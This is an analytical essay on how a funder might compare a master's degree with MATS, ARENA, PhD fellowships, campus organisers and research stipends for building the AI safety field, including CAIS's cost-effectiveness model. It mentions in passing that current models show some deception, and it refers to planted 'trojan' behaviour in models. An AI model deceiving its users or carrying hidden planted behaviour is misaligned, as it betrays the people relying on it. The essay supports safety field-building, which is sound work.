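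Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after its programmes, and believes it was the main influence on a large share of them. It used AI to search for past participants and then checked each person by hand, so the jobs are probably real. It is much less clear how many of the 80 would have taken such jobs anyway, because Kairos surveyed participants before and after its programmes but reports no comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

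Careers can also take a long time to change. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He took a master's and started a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work, began safety research in 2022, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A follow-up one year after he got the book would have missed his later safety work. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start doing useful work within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years, but this estimate doesn't cover its other participants.

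The mathematics graduate could collect better evidence by asking classmates about their plans before the reading group starts and again a year later. The answers that matter would be about decisions that require giving something up, such as changing a thesis topic or turning down another job.

### Discussions or technical projects

Organisers disagree about what campus AI safety groups should offer machine-learning students. One side points to a machine-learning club at Berkeley that admits only about 7 per cent of applicants, and whose 50 members spend 15 hours a week on courses and projects without pay. Ambitious students join because the projects can turn into published papers and the other members are good. These organisers argue that a group offering philosophical discussion will attract people who like discussing AI and miss the ones who could do the research.

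Organisers at Georgia Tech ran a track at the university's main AI hackathon, and about half the people who submitted a project later took the introductory course or became engaged members. This is some evidence that such events bring students in, but finishing a hackathon project already takes commitment, so these students may have been the most likely to join anyway.

The other side worries about who the projects attract. An Oxford organiser said that so many machine-learning students want research experience that a group offering it first could end up training people who mainly want to do capabilities work. Oxford therefore put its projects after a reading group. Organisers at the workshop also voted seven to two and a half against hands-on content in introductory courses, and reported that few people finish coding exercises at home. Georgia Tech is now moving its introductory course away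 from technical papers and towards strategy and the case for AI safety.

Discussion seems a better start than projects for students on a machine-learning master's. They already spend most of the week on technical work, and their lecturers may never explain why someone would worry about losing control of an AI system. A few weeks of discussion would show who cares about that problem, and the mathematics graduate could then offer those students a workshop or a shared thesis topic. The argument for starting with projects is stronger for undergraduates, who have fewer other ways to get research experience.

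### Whether a student group is the right model

Some critics think that universities are a good place to find future safety researchers, but that building a community there is a bad way to find them. When groups began to specialise in AI safety, one critic argued that fewer than 1 per cent of members would get a job in the field. Safety teams were already getting about 100 applications per post, mostly from underqualified people. Student clubs also spend a lot of time on socials and other events that don't prepare anyone for research. The critic thought organisers should instead recruit people for specific jobs and send beginners to existing online courses.

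Defenders replied that ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and that people are more likely to take part in something local and in person. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, by an organiser who helped run the groups at MIT and Harvard, argues that AI safety groups attract more people with relevant skills than general effective altruism groups do, including graduate students and professors. Members don't have to accept a whole philosophy of doing good to care about AI. This is a good reason to prefer AI safety groups to general effective altruism groups, but it doesn't show that either is better than targeted recruiting.

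The critic's alternative also gives a funder a useful comparison. In two hours, the mathematics graduate could email her class a link to BlueDot's online course, so a funder should credit the 34 hours she spends on a reading group only with what they achieve beyond that email. They might achieve quite a lot, since a classmate who would never apply for an online course may come to a discussion with friends and free pizza. The best results of student organising are also hard to match with an email. MATS, for example, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

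### Whether recruiting more people does harm

Critics also worry that fast recruiting produces more researchers than there are jobs, adds to the hype about AI, and fills the field with people who repeat other people's opinions. Ryan Kidd of MATS answered these worries in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). On jobs, he replied that three MATS alumni had already started teams or organisations that hired others, but a reading group can't count on producing a founder.

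Kidd's reply about hype applies better to a master's degree. The median MATS participant at the time was already a graduate student in machine learning or a related subject, and only 10 per cent were undergraduates, so Kidd thought most of them would have worked in AI anyway. That is even more likely for people who have enrolled on a machine-learning master's. Kidd also guessed that one extra safety researcher does enough good to offset the harm from five to ten extra capabilities researchers, because so much capabilities work makes little difference. If so, a campus group would do harm overall only if it led more than five extra people into capabilities work for each extra safety researcher. But Kidd had no data for this ratio, and he has an interest in a high one because he runs a training programme.

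A commenter on Kairos's 2026 announcement raised the concern that good safety work may let AI companies move faster. Someone who advises student groups replied that Kairos selects people who care about the outcome and helps them judge whether working at a leading AI company is a good idea. The commenter wanted more, such as a programme that encourages people to leave if they think they are making things worse. A reading group could spend one of its six meetings on the arguments against working at an AI company, though it can't settle the question.

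The worry about borrowed opinions is more serious for a small group led by a newcomer. MATS makes participants write a plan that names the danger their research addresses, and it mixes people with different mentors so that they argue with each other, but the mathematics graduate's classmates might hear only her version. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group, describes asking participants at the end of a course which problem was most pressing. Two with no background in AI chose AI safety, which the organiser took as a sign that something had gone wrong. Students on a machine-learning master's are better able to argue back, and she should assign them strong criticism of AI safety as well as the case for it.

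In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd returned to the fear that growth would lower the field's quality. He noted that the leading AI companies had grown two- or threefold a year without seeming to worry that their quality would fall. But a company can tell from its products and revenue whether it has hired badly, while AI safety researchers have no comparable measure and so might not notice a decline for years.

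### Telling classmates who is paying

A student who promotes AI safety on campus might lose her classmates' trust if they learned from someone else that an AI safety funder had paid for her degree. Classmates would similarly want to know if an oil company was paying the fees of a student who ran a reading group on energy policy, however fair her reading list was. Nobody seems to have studied this, but the damage could spread beyond the funded student if sceptical classmates concluded that people only promote AI safety for money.

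The best way to answer this distrust is to tell people about the funding early. At the first meeting, and on any sign-up form, she could say, "An AI safety charity is paying for my degree, and I told them I'd run this group." She should name the charity and say whether she would lose money if she stopped organising or if few people came. She should also tell any professor she asks to supervise safety topics, and acknowledge the grant in her thesis. It would be odd to mention the funder every time she talked about AI over lunch, but she should do so before encouraging a friend to change careers.

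Being open about her funding won't help a student much if she is vague about the subject. Organisers at the workshop voted nine to a half that advertising should mention catastrophic risks. They also voted eight to three and a half against being "as truthful as possible" in outreach, "including being ~doomy". That wording combines honesty with a gloomy tone, so it is unclear which they were rejecting. In Buenos Aires, organisers played down catastrophic risks at first and introduced them gradually through the reading. A physics professor who came to learn about bias in her research was surprised by how much more AI safety involved, but she kept coming. A funded student has less room for this approach, because people could reasonably feel that the student had recruited them under false pretences.

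Her classmates also have a right to privacy. A funder will want to know what the group achieved, and she may be tempted to send the names of promising people. Kairos is building a shared database of programme participants, who must consent to being included and can see their data and opt out. She should follow the same rule and send only totals unless a classmate has agreed to more.

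## What the same money buys elsewhere

An overseas student's year at Cambridge costs about $88,500. A funder could instead pay for two places at MATS, five to seven on ARENA's engineering course in London, or about two years of a PhD fellowship. It could also employ a campus organiser for ten months or support a researcher for most of a year. The $46,700 that a home student needs would cover one MATS place, by MATS's own estimate. The mathematics graduate may not be ready for all of these options, but a funder that turns her down can spend the money on someone who is ready.

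### A place at MATS

MATS fellows spend ten to twelve weeks on a safety research project, usually in Berkeley or London, under a mentor from an AI company, a government institute or a charity. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, and paid for housing, meals, travel and a research manager. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in an appeal for money to expand that year's programmes.

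That estimate may be too low. The stipend and computing budget take up $27,000, which leaves $13,800 for twelve weeks of housing, food and staff time in two expensive cities. Other grants may cover part of the cost. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,321,550 for the research projects of the winter 2024–25 group, or about $23,000 per fellow if there were 100. Computing is also becoming a larger share of the cost. For autumn 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, nearly twice the summer rate for computing. A tuition grant normally includes nothing for computing, so a master's student has to rely on her department's machines.

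In summer 2025, 75 of 98 fellows continued into an extension of six months or more. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* programme page, the extension provides $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing, so six months cost $94,080. If three-quarters of fellows continue, the expected cost of admitting one is $40,800 plus 75 per cent of $94,080, or about $111,000. That is more than the overseas student's year at Cambridge costs, but a fellow who stays for the extension does nearly nine months of safety research, while the Cambridge student does one thesis.

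MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes do. It says that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security and that 10 per cent founded organisations or teams, but it gives no response rate for either figure. In its autumn 2025 call for applicants, MATS also counted more than 200 alumni at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, a figure outsiders could check against public profiles. That is roughly 44 per cent of the 450 or so people MATS had trained by then, though some of these alumni may not work on safety.

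The alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 is harder to interpret. It had 123 respondents, about 28 per cent of the 446 people MATS counted as alumni at around that time. MATS analysed 106 of the responses. Its table puts 95 per cent at AI safety organisations, but its written summary gives a range of 50 to over 80 per cent. Among respondents from the fourth to seventh programmes, 77 per cent had published something since the fellowship, compared with 36 per cent of those from the two most recent programmes. A funder that checked after six months would therefore miss many of the publications.

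Alumni also credit MATS with results that other programmes could claim. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. But he had already taken a machine-learning master's and started a PhD, so a funder that had paid for his master's could have claimed credit for Apollo too.

MATS is large enough to compare people who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, which a fund paying for one or two degrees a year can't do. It now runs three programmes a year. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS offered places to about 120 and put another 63 on a waiting list. In a review of its selection methods, MATS (2026) found that application data explained only about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. This suggests that an extra place would go to someone nearly as good as the current fellows.

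The bigger constraint is mentors' time. MATS (2025) matched its 98 summer fellows with 57 mentors, or about 1.7 fellows per mentor. If a mentor spends an hour a week with each fellow, each fellow takes about 12 hours of the mentor's time during the programme and another 26 during a six-month extension. Experienced safety researchers could have spent those hours on their own work or on new employees.

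Fellows get a reference from someone safety employers know, and they meet the people who hire. Kidd told Into AI Safety that someone who spends three months in the Bay Area or London and then goes home gets much of the benefit of living there.

### Short courses

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches the engineering skills that safety researchers use. The program runs for five weeks in London. The first week is optional, and the last is for individual projects. Participants work in pairs on programming exercises. They build and examine language models, train AI systems by rewarding them for good results, and write tests for dangerous abilities.

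ARENA doesn't publish its cost per participant, but a funder can estimate it from a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) reports a grant of £817,200, or about $1 million. ARENA's September 2025 course had 27 participants. If the grant paid for two courses of that size, each place cost about $18,500; if it paid for three, each place cost about $12,300.

A reader questioned whether five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to find out that AI safety isn't for you. ARENA replied that one more participant costs relatively little, because the programme covers only travel and accommodation. That is a good reason to fill an empty place on an existing course, but a funder of a new course also has to pay for teachers and an office.

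ARENA's most recent course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and drew 571 applications. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished, and ARENA surveyed all 26 before the course began and again on its last day. Their average rating of their own skill in testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten, and in interpretability from 3.7 to about 6.4. They thought they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone. On that estimate, the course saved each of them 4.6 weeks, at a cost of roughly $2,700 to $4,000 per week saved. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, and the saving could be much larger for someone like that.

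The survey is weaker evidence about jobs. Six of the 26 had full-time safety posts lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through being at ARENA's London office. The pattern was similar on the previous course, where ARENA reported that 24 participants were applying for full-time technical safety jobs or planned to. ARENA asked on the last day, which was too early to show how many people the course helped into work. The response rate is excellent, but a survey of the same people a year later would be more useful to a funder.

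Judging by its intake, ARENA is also a poor substitute for a first education in machine learning. Twenty of the 26 participants held or were studying for graduate degrees (twelve doctorates and eight master's). Eight participants had come from safety jobs or fellowships. Many people evidently still want this training after a degree, which suggests that universities don't teach all of it.

ML4Good runs shorter residential bootcamps that spend more time on general AI safety and less on engineering. *Spring '26 bootcamps* advertises technical and governance courses in France, Germany, South Africa and Canada. Participants agree to 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to answer surveys afterwards. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommended grants, lists £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years for these bootcamps. The listing doesn't give the number of places.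 If the money paid for ten bootcamps of 20 people, each place would cost about $4,800, and if it paid for five, about $9,500. Even the higher figure is about a ninth of the overseas Cambridge budget. A bootcamp could be a sensible way to test someone's interest before paying for anything longer, but it lasts only a few days and can't replace a year of courses.

The mathematics graduate could also learn while keeping her job and salary. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who can't pause their work or studies. The funder would find out whether she can finish something difficult in her spare time, which is some evidence about whether she could run a reading group during a demanding degree.

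### Part of a PhD

A PhD fellowship pays a student's living costs and often tuition while she does research at a university. In April 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1 million over five years for that year's AI fellows, whom it chose from 397 applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives the number of fellows as four but names five. The cost per fellow was about $250,000 if there were four or $200,000 if there were five, which is $50,000 or $40,000 a year.

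| Class | Total over five years | Fellows | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2,325,000 | 8 | $290,600 |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | 10 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 4 or 5 | $250,000 or $200,000 |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 | 11 | $167,300 |

The cost per fellow was 42 per cent lower in 2022 than in 2019, perhaps because later classes included more students who were partway through a PhD or had other funding. The 2022 class is the most recent in the listing.

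All five fellows named in 2021 were already at Stanford, Berkeley or MIT, or about to start there, so they could probably have done a PhD without the fellowship. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year. Two of them, Jesse Mu and Meena Jagadeesan, already had master's degrees. The other three didn't, so a master's isn't essential even for very selective PhD funding.

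Open Philanthropy let the fellows decide which research would be most valuable, and their interests varied. Collin Burns wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy and aligned with human values, and Tan Zhi-Xuan studied how to infer people's goals. Jagadeesan worked on the incentives that automated decisions create. Jared Quincy Davis was interested in applying advances in machine learning to physical systems, and in how AI might speed up technological progress. A funder that wanted only safety research would have had to choose fellows more narrowly or put conditions on the funding.

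About one applicant in 80 to 100 was selected, so the fellows would probably have done well anyway. Even with a complete record of their later careers, it would be hard to tell what the money changed. The same difficulty applies to the Future of Life Institute's current PhD fellowship, which pays a stipend of $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over five years, not counting tuition.

A funder with $88,500 would do better to support a PhD student who has run out of money than one who is about to start. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Chad DeChant $90,000 to finish his PhD, about what a year at Cambridge costs an overseas student. A first-year PhD student would need several more years of support, which the university would probably provide anyway.

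### A paid organiser on campus

At the $105,000 starting salary that Kairos offers staff who support university groups, $88,500 would pay for about 1,550 hours of work, before overheads. The mathematics graduate would have about 90 hours for organising, so a funder that mainly wants to reach students should pay an organiser instead.

The cost per participant depends on how many places one organiser can manage. Georgia Tech's group gave out 169 places on its introductory courses in 2025–26, with about ten volunteers. If a paid organiser managed a third as many, a year's salary would come to $105,000 ÷ 56, or about $1,900 a place. If 9 per cent of those 56 people went on to fellowships or jobs, as at Georgia Tech, there would be five of them, at $21,000 each. At the lower rate estimated from BlueDot's courses, the 56 places would produce 0.8 of a career, or about $131,000 per career. The two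 rates count different things, since a fellowship may last only a few months. Neither rate comes from a comparison with similar students who had no organiser.

A paid organiser takes up little of senior researchers' time beyond the occasional talk. The work can also train the organiser for a job that is harder to fill than junior researcher. Kidd ran an effective altruism group at his Australian university for three or four years, mostly alongside a physics PhD. He was then one of five participants in the MATS pilot, where he gave the organisers recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next programme. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but Kidd mentions the university group as part of his earlier experience of managing projects and people.

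Organising comes with no degree and little supervised research, so it suits someone who likes running things. If the mathematics graduate is more excited about her reading group than her thesis, the funder might offer her a salary to organise instead.

### A stipend for someone who can already do research

Some people have a good project and the skills to do it, and need only money to live on. At the rate MATS uses for its extension, $88,500 would support one such person for eleven and a half months. If the work also needed $8,000 of computing a month, the money would last less than six months.

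MATS's extension offers some evidence on what such funding produces, though fellows also get an office, contacts and often a mentor. From April to July 2024, 36 people took part. In surveys and interviews about five months after the extension ended, MATS found that 27 of them (75 per cent) had published their results, including as papers, forum posts and code, although a forum post takes much less work than a paper. All 36 had also passed MATS's selection twice, so a funder shouldn't expect the same rate from people who apply with a proposal and no mentor.

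Funding a researcher can occasionally lead to a new organisation. Manifund lets chosen individuals decide where to give its donors' money. Its *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus grew and later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which led to a $160 million grant. Manifund argues that a few such successes can prove its programme's value, but donors would also need to know the total cost of the grants that achieved little. If one in 50 grants of this size did as well, each success would cost about $7.2 million, which might still be a good price.

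Timaeus also appears among MATS's successes, and Kidd was one of the four people behind the Manifund grant. A funder comparing fellowships with direct grants would double-count Timaeus by crediting it in full to both.

The risk with direct funding is that a researcher works alone on a bad idea for months. Kidd recalls that many people moved to the Bay Area in summer 2022, when money was plentiful, and very few of them got jobs. A stipend is much safer if the applicant has already finished a project and has someone who will read drafts every few weeks, but the mathematics graduate doesn't have either yet.

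### Who would have paid for the alternatives

These comparisons assume that the funder's money pays for places that would not otherwise exist. But Coefficient Giving already funds MATS well, as Kidd acknowledges, and has also supported ARENA and ML4Good. If a smaller funder pays for a MATS place that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded, it saves Coefficient Giving $40,800 and adds no new place. If there is a 50 per cent chance of this, each extra place costs the smaller funder an average of $81,600, close to the overseas Cambridge budget.

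Kidd told Into AI Safety that other funders struggle to find good projects that Coefficient Giving has missed. He runs a programme that Coefficient Giving supports, so he may overrate its judgement, but small funders do need to look for gaps. A single student's tuition may be one, since a large foundation has little reason to spend staff time on it. Many master's students would find the money elsewhere, though, so the funder has to compare how much difference its money would make to a student and to MATS. Both estimates are uncertain, but the funder can ask the student and MATS what they would do without the money.

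### The options side by side

The table uses the estimates above. "Safety mentors' time" means the time of experienced safety researchers, who are the hardest people in the field to replace.

| Option | Cost | Duration | Safety mentors' time | Credential gained | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught master's | $46,700 (Cambridge, home) to $192,700 (Carnegie Mellon, overseas) | 1 to 2 years | None, unless one supervises the thesis | A degree that universities and governments recognise | Weak: a few individual cases |
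| MATS place | $40,800, or about $111,000 with the likely cost of an extension | 10 to 12 weeks, often followed by 6 to 12 months | About 12 hours, plus 26 for a six-month extension | A mentor's reference and often a publication | Moderate on careers, weak on cause: MATS's own figures, with no comparison group |
| ARENA place | About $12,300 to $18,500 | 5 weeks | A few talks shared by about 27 people | A selective course that safety employers may know | Weak on jobs: everyone who finished replied, but on the last day |
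| ML4Good place | Perhaps $4,800 to $9,500 | Days | Little | Course attendance | Weak: surveys of participants, with an uncertain cost per place |
| PhD fellowship | $40,000 to $50,000 a year | Up to 5 years | Little, if the university supervises | A doctorate | Weak on cause: the funder chose about one applicant in 80 to 100 |
| Campus organiser | $105,000 a year, or perhaps $1,900 a participant | 1 year or more | Occasional talks | Experience of running programmes | Weak: groups count their own placements |
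| Research stipend | $7,680 a month, or $15,680 with computing | 6 to 12 months | Varies; an hour every other week would be 13 to 26 hours | Finished research | Weak: one group of 36, plus selected successes |

The evidence is best for MATS. A strong applicant who can get in will usually gain more from it than from a taught master's, because she would spend all her time on research and her mentor's reference would count for more with safety employers than a master's degree. The cost difference is much less clear once the MATS extension is included.

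### When the master's still wins

A master's makes most sense for someone with strong academic ability who lacks the mathematics or coding for a fellowship. ARENA selects for skill in Python, the main programming language of machine learning, and says it isn't a true entry-level programme. A physicist who has written little code might struggle to get in and could benefit from a year of structured courses. But there may be few such people who could get a place on a highly ranked master's, because these programmes also select for technical preparation and are unlikely to admit someone weak in both mathematics and programming. The mathematics graduate has already worked in programming for two years, so ARENA or a part-time course looks like a better next step for her.

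A fellowship also can't replace a degree that a government or university requires. Some European PhD programmes require a master's, and a degree may let someone from abroad stay on a graduate visa while they look for work. About half of MATS fellows are international, so foreign nationality alone isn't a reason to choose the degree. The funder should ask which PhD or visa the applicant wants and check that this master's would qualify her for it.

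If a department has no safety activity, the chance to reach its students can strengthen an already strong case for funding a graduate to study there, because, unlike a paid organiser, she would be choosing a thesis topic alongside them. But her organising time is worth only a small part of the grant, so it can't justify funding a degree that does little for her.

The strongest general argument for a master's is that the university supplies the teachers, so the student can learn to run experiments and write up results without using a safety mentor's time. But many graduates would then apply to MATS. An overseas Cambridge student who did both would cost funders $129,300 before any extension, and she would still need a safety mentor, though she might make better use of the mentor's time.

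## Estimating the value of a grant

A master's, a MATS place and a research stipend produce different things, so a funder needs a common unit to compare them. One option is to estimate how many extra years of safety research each grant would lead to, giving less weight to later years. The estimate will be rough, but making it shows which assumptions matter most.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

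The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building charity, commissioned a detailed model of this kind in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies it to several programmes for school and university students. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is 2,000 hours of research done now by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist is at their most productive and works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

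Other people's research counts for more or less than this, according to a formula:

QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up a participant's research over the 60 years after the programme starts. Role and ability are outside the integral because the model holds them constant over a career.

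| Factor | Meaning | Values in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Worth of an hour's work compared with a research scientist's | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Research ability compared with the average in machine learning | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students, 10 for an exceptional researcher |
| Labour | Time spent on research | 1 for 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year |
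| Relevance | Worth of the topic compared with adversarial robustness | 0 for topics CAIS thinks matter little for safety, 10 for finding hidden behaviour planted in a model ("trojans") |
| Productivity | Output compared with the person's own peak | About 0.5 halfway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Worth of later research compared with research now | 0.8 after one year, 0.33 after five |
| Chance of staying | Probability that the person still works in AI | Falls over time |

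The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs its participants would produce with it, minus the number they would produce without it. The programme's cost-effectiveness is this benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

The modellers start with an example in which $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years after graduating. The programme would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something with no relevance to safety. All the other factors equal 1, so each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1 million. The whole benefit comes from the change of topic, because the programme does not make any student more likely to become a researcher.

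They then made the assumptions more realistic in stages. The table shows the results for three programmes: stipends for undergraduates doing safety research, an expensive and active student group at a top university, and ML Safety Scholars, a summer course that CAIS has since discontinued.

| QARYs per $1 million after including | Undergraduate stipends | Student group | ML Safety Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
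| Costs and number of participants | 560 | 520 | 190 |
| Chances of reaching each role | 2,600 | 470 | 270 |
| Ability and relevance | 18,000 | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | **340** | **140** | **19** |

The last step divides the figure for stipends by about 50, because students do most of their research many years later. It divides the student group's figure by only about 20, because some members are PhD students who start research sooner.

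The modellers also estimated the value of funding researchers directly. Funding a research scientist for a year at $500,000 would produce 170 QARYs per $1 million, while funding a PhD student for five years at a total of $250,000 would produce 35. The modellers assumed that both work on trojans and have ten times the average ability, so a year of the scientist's work is worth about 100 QARYs before small reductions bring it to 84. When readers asked why the PhD student produced so much less, one of the modellers roughly calculated the student's total as 100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (role) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (time discount) = 12.5 QARYs. More exact inputs bring this close to the published 8.7.

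Undergraduate stipends come out ten times better than PhD funding at least partly because the model counts a stipend student's research over a whole career but stops counting a PhD student's when the funding ends. If the PhD student stayed on the same topic for ten more years, the model's weights would add up to 98 QARYs, before adjusting for productivity or the chance of leaving AI. This could put PhD funding ahead of the stipends.

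### How far to trust the inputs

The modellers call their assumptions first-pass guesses. Most came second-hand from people who had thought about them only briefly, and the modellers then adjusted the guesses to be consistent with each other and with the views of CAIS staff. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which from CAIS's opinions. Another reader searched the published code for the assumption that funded researchers have ten times the average ability, and found every ability setting equal to one.

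Relevance is the most contentious input. The modellers say that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold, while the gap between the stipends and the PhD student is only tenfold. They found the results surprisingly stable when they varied some less disputed inputs. However, they changed students' job prospects by only about a third in either direction, which is much less than a funder's uncertainty about one applicant.

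*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) shows how multiplying small guesses can produce a large estimate. It uses the same formula and estimates 29,000 QARYs per $1 million for a social event at a machine-learning conference. The event cost $5,200, and the estimate assumes that attendees would shift their research very slightly towards topics CAIS prefers. The modellers based such shifts on practitioners' beliefs, which they admit is not a robust method. A funder that took the result literally would stop paying for education and fund social events instead.

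CAIS did not model master's degrees, and its figure for undergraduate stipends is a poor substitute. The published numbers imply that $50,000 paid for about 24 students, or roughly $2,100 each. A $90,000 master's grant would cost as much as about 43 of these stipends, so to be equally cost-effective it would have to change one student's future research about 43 times as much as a stipend does.

The model also counts only technical safety research. If the mathematics graduate used her degree to get a job in AI policy, her work would count for nothing. If she became a research engineer, each hour of her work would count for a tenth of a scientist's. If she finished a PhD, it would count for 0.67 of a scientist's on average, mostly because of a small chance that she would become a professor. That makes her work after the PhD 6.7 times as valuable as an engineer's. But if she finishes the PhD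 in year 7 and could have been an engineer from year 2, the time discount reduces that ratio to about 2.2, leaving aside the research she does during the PhD. Safety organisations that are short of good engineers would probably dispute the low weight for engineers.

### A simpler example

A funder assessing one student can leave out role, ability and topic, and count only years of safety work. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a master's degree.

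Suppose a grant of $90,000, about what an overseas student needs for a year at Cambridge, raises the mathematics graduate's chance of a ten-year safety career from 20 to 30 per cent. The funder decides in year 0, and she would start work in year 2. Each year of work is weighted by 0.8ᵗ, where t is the number of years since the decision, so her first year is worth 0.64 and her tenth, in year 11, is worth 0.09. The ten years add up to 2.86 discounted years. Since the grant raises her chance of this career by ten percentage points, the direct gain is 0.1 × 2.86 = 0.29 discounted years.

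Suppose that for every twenty students like her, organising also produces one extra researcher among their classmates, or 0.05 per student. A ten-year career starting in year 3 is worth 2.29 discounted years, so this adds 0.11 to the total. That brings it to 0.40, and the grant costs about $225,000 per discounted year.

The funder could instead pay someone who can already do safety research. Suppose a year of that person's work, starting immediately, costs $120,000. To match that, the $90,000 grant would have to produce 0.75 discounted years. If the recruits still add 0.11, the student's own career has to supply the other 0.64. The grant would then need to raise her chance of a safety career from 20 per cent to about 42 per cent, instead of to 30. A year of courses might do that for someone with one specific obstacle, but it's a lot to expect for a typical applicant.

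A cheaper degree makes the comparison much closer. A home student at Cambridge needs about $46,700, so the same gain of 0.40 would cost $117,000 per discounted year. But she can also get a government loan, so she is more likely to enrol without the grant.

### Which assumptions matter most

The example assumes that any safety career would start at the same time with or without the grant, but she might start sooner without it. Suppose that without the degree she would still have a 20 per cent chance of a safety career, but would begin in year 1. Starting earlier makes that career worth 3.57 discounted years. Her expected contribution is then 0.71 without the grant and 0.86 with it, so the year spent studying halves the direct gain, from 0.29 to 0.14. With the recruits, the total gain is 0.26 and the cost is about $350,000 per discounted year.

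The loss is larger if she would have enrolled without the grant. If the chance of that is 70 per cent, only 30 per cent of the original gain remains, and each discounted year costs $750,000. This leaves out the benefits of free time and lower debt. She may also need the grant to run the reading group. If so, the funder can count all of the 0.11 discounted years from recruits as well as 30 per cent of her own gain, which lowers the cost to $450,000 per discounted year.

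| Change to the example | Gain in discounted years | Cost per discounted year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $225,000 |
| She recruits nobody | 0.29 | $315,000 |
| She would otherwise start in year 1 | 0.26 | $350,000 |
| 20% chance she would enrol anyway | 0.32 | $281,000 |
| 70% chance she would enrol anyway | 0.12 | $750,000 |
| 70% chance she would enrol anyway, but would organise only with the grant | 0.20 | $450,000 |
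| Others would have done half the work | 0.20 | $450,000 |
| She recruits a fifth of a researcher | 0.74 | $121,000 |

The row in which others would have done half the work accounts for the runners-up who would have taken her job or her recruits' jobs. Several of these problems can apply to the same student, and their effects multiply together. If there is a 70 per cent chance that she would enrol without the grant, and others would have done half the work, the gain is 0.06 and the cost is $1.5 million.

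The last row uses the earlier estimate based on BlueDot's courses. The example uses a quarter of that, to allow for dropouts and for classmates who would have found a course online. The higher figure would make the grant nearly as good as paying a researcher, but most of the benefit would then come from recruiting. A paid organiser could recruit the same fifth of a career for about $26,000, at the estimated $131,000 per career.

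### The salaries the calculation leaves out

The $120,000 stipend includes the researcher's pay, while the $90,000 grant covers only the degree. Leaving out the mathematics graduate's pay for ten years of safety work makes training look cheaper than it is.

The grant adds an expected 1.5 years of work before discounting, with one year from the student and half a year from her recruits. At $100,000 a year, their salaries would total $150,000. Adding the cost of the degree brings the total to $240,000, or $600,000 per discounted year of work. A funder might reasonably discount later spending too. If it discounted the salaries at the same 20 per cent as the research, the cost would be $325,000 per discounted year.

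How much of her salary to include depends on who would pay it. If she worked at a safety charity, her salary would come from the same limited pool of donations as the grant. If a university or a large AI company employed her, the safety funder might pay nothing. The comparison also omits a possible benefit of the stipend, because it counts only the funded year, and a researcher who does well that year may stay in the field for many more.

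### Why later research counts for less

The 20 per cent discount affects the result more than most of the other assumptions do. CAIS's modellers defend it by pointing out that new areas of machine learning often grow exponentially. One researcher in a field of three can influence its direction far more than one in a field of 300. They suggest that if interpretability had started a year earlier, the area might now have 20 per cent more researchers. They also consider 30 per cent plausible, and say that expecting faster AI progress would raise the rate.

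Others think that the most useful safety work will need more advanced AI models and better theories than exist now, and that research in 2030 could therefore be worth at least as much as research today. The modellers reply that current models already show some forms of deception, and that methods for testing today's systems should carry over to later ones.

| Yearly discount | Value of a ten-year career from year 2 | Total gain from the example grant | Cost per discounted year |
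|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1.50 | $60,000 |
| 10% | 5.28 | 0.76 | $118,000 |
| 20% | 2.86 | 0.40 | $225,000 |
| 30% | 1.59 | 0.21 | $420,000 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 | $1.44 million |

The grant matches the $120,000 stipend at a discount rate of 10 per cent, but costs three and a half times as much at 30 per cent. Two funders who agree about the applicant could therefore reach opposite decisions because they use different rates. CAIS's modellers found that the rate usually made little difference when they compared student programmes, since most of them produce researchers at about the same time. It matters much more when a funder compares a student with someone who can start work next month.

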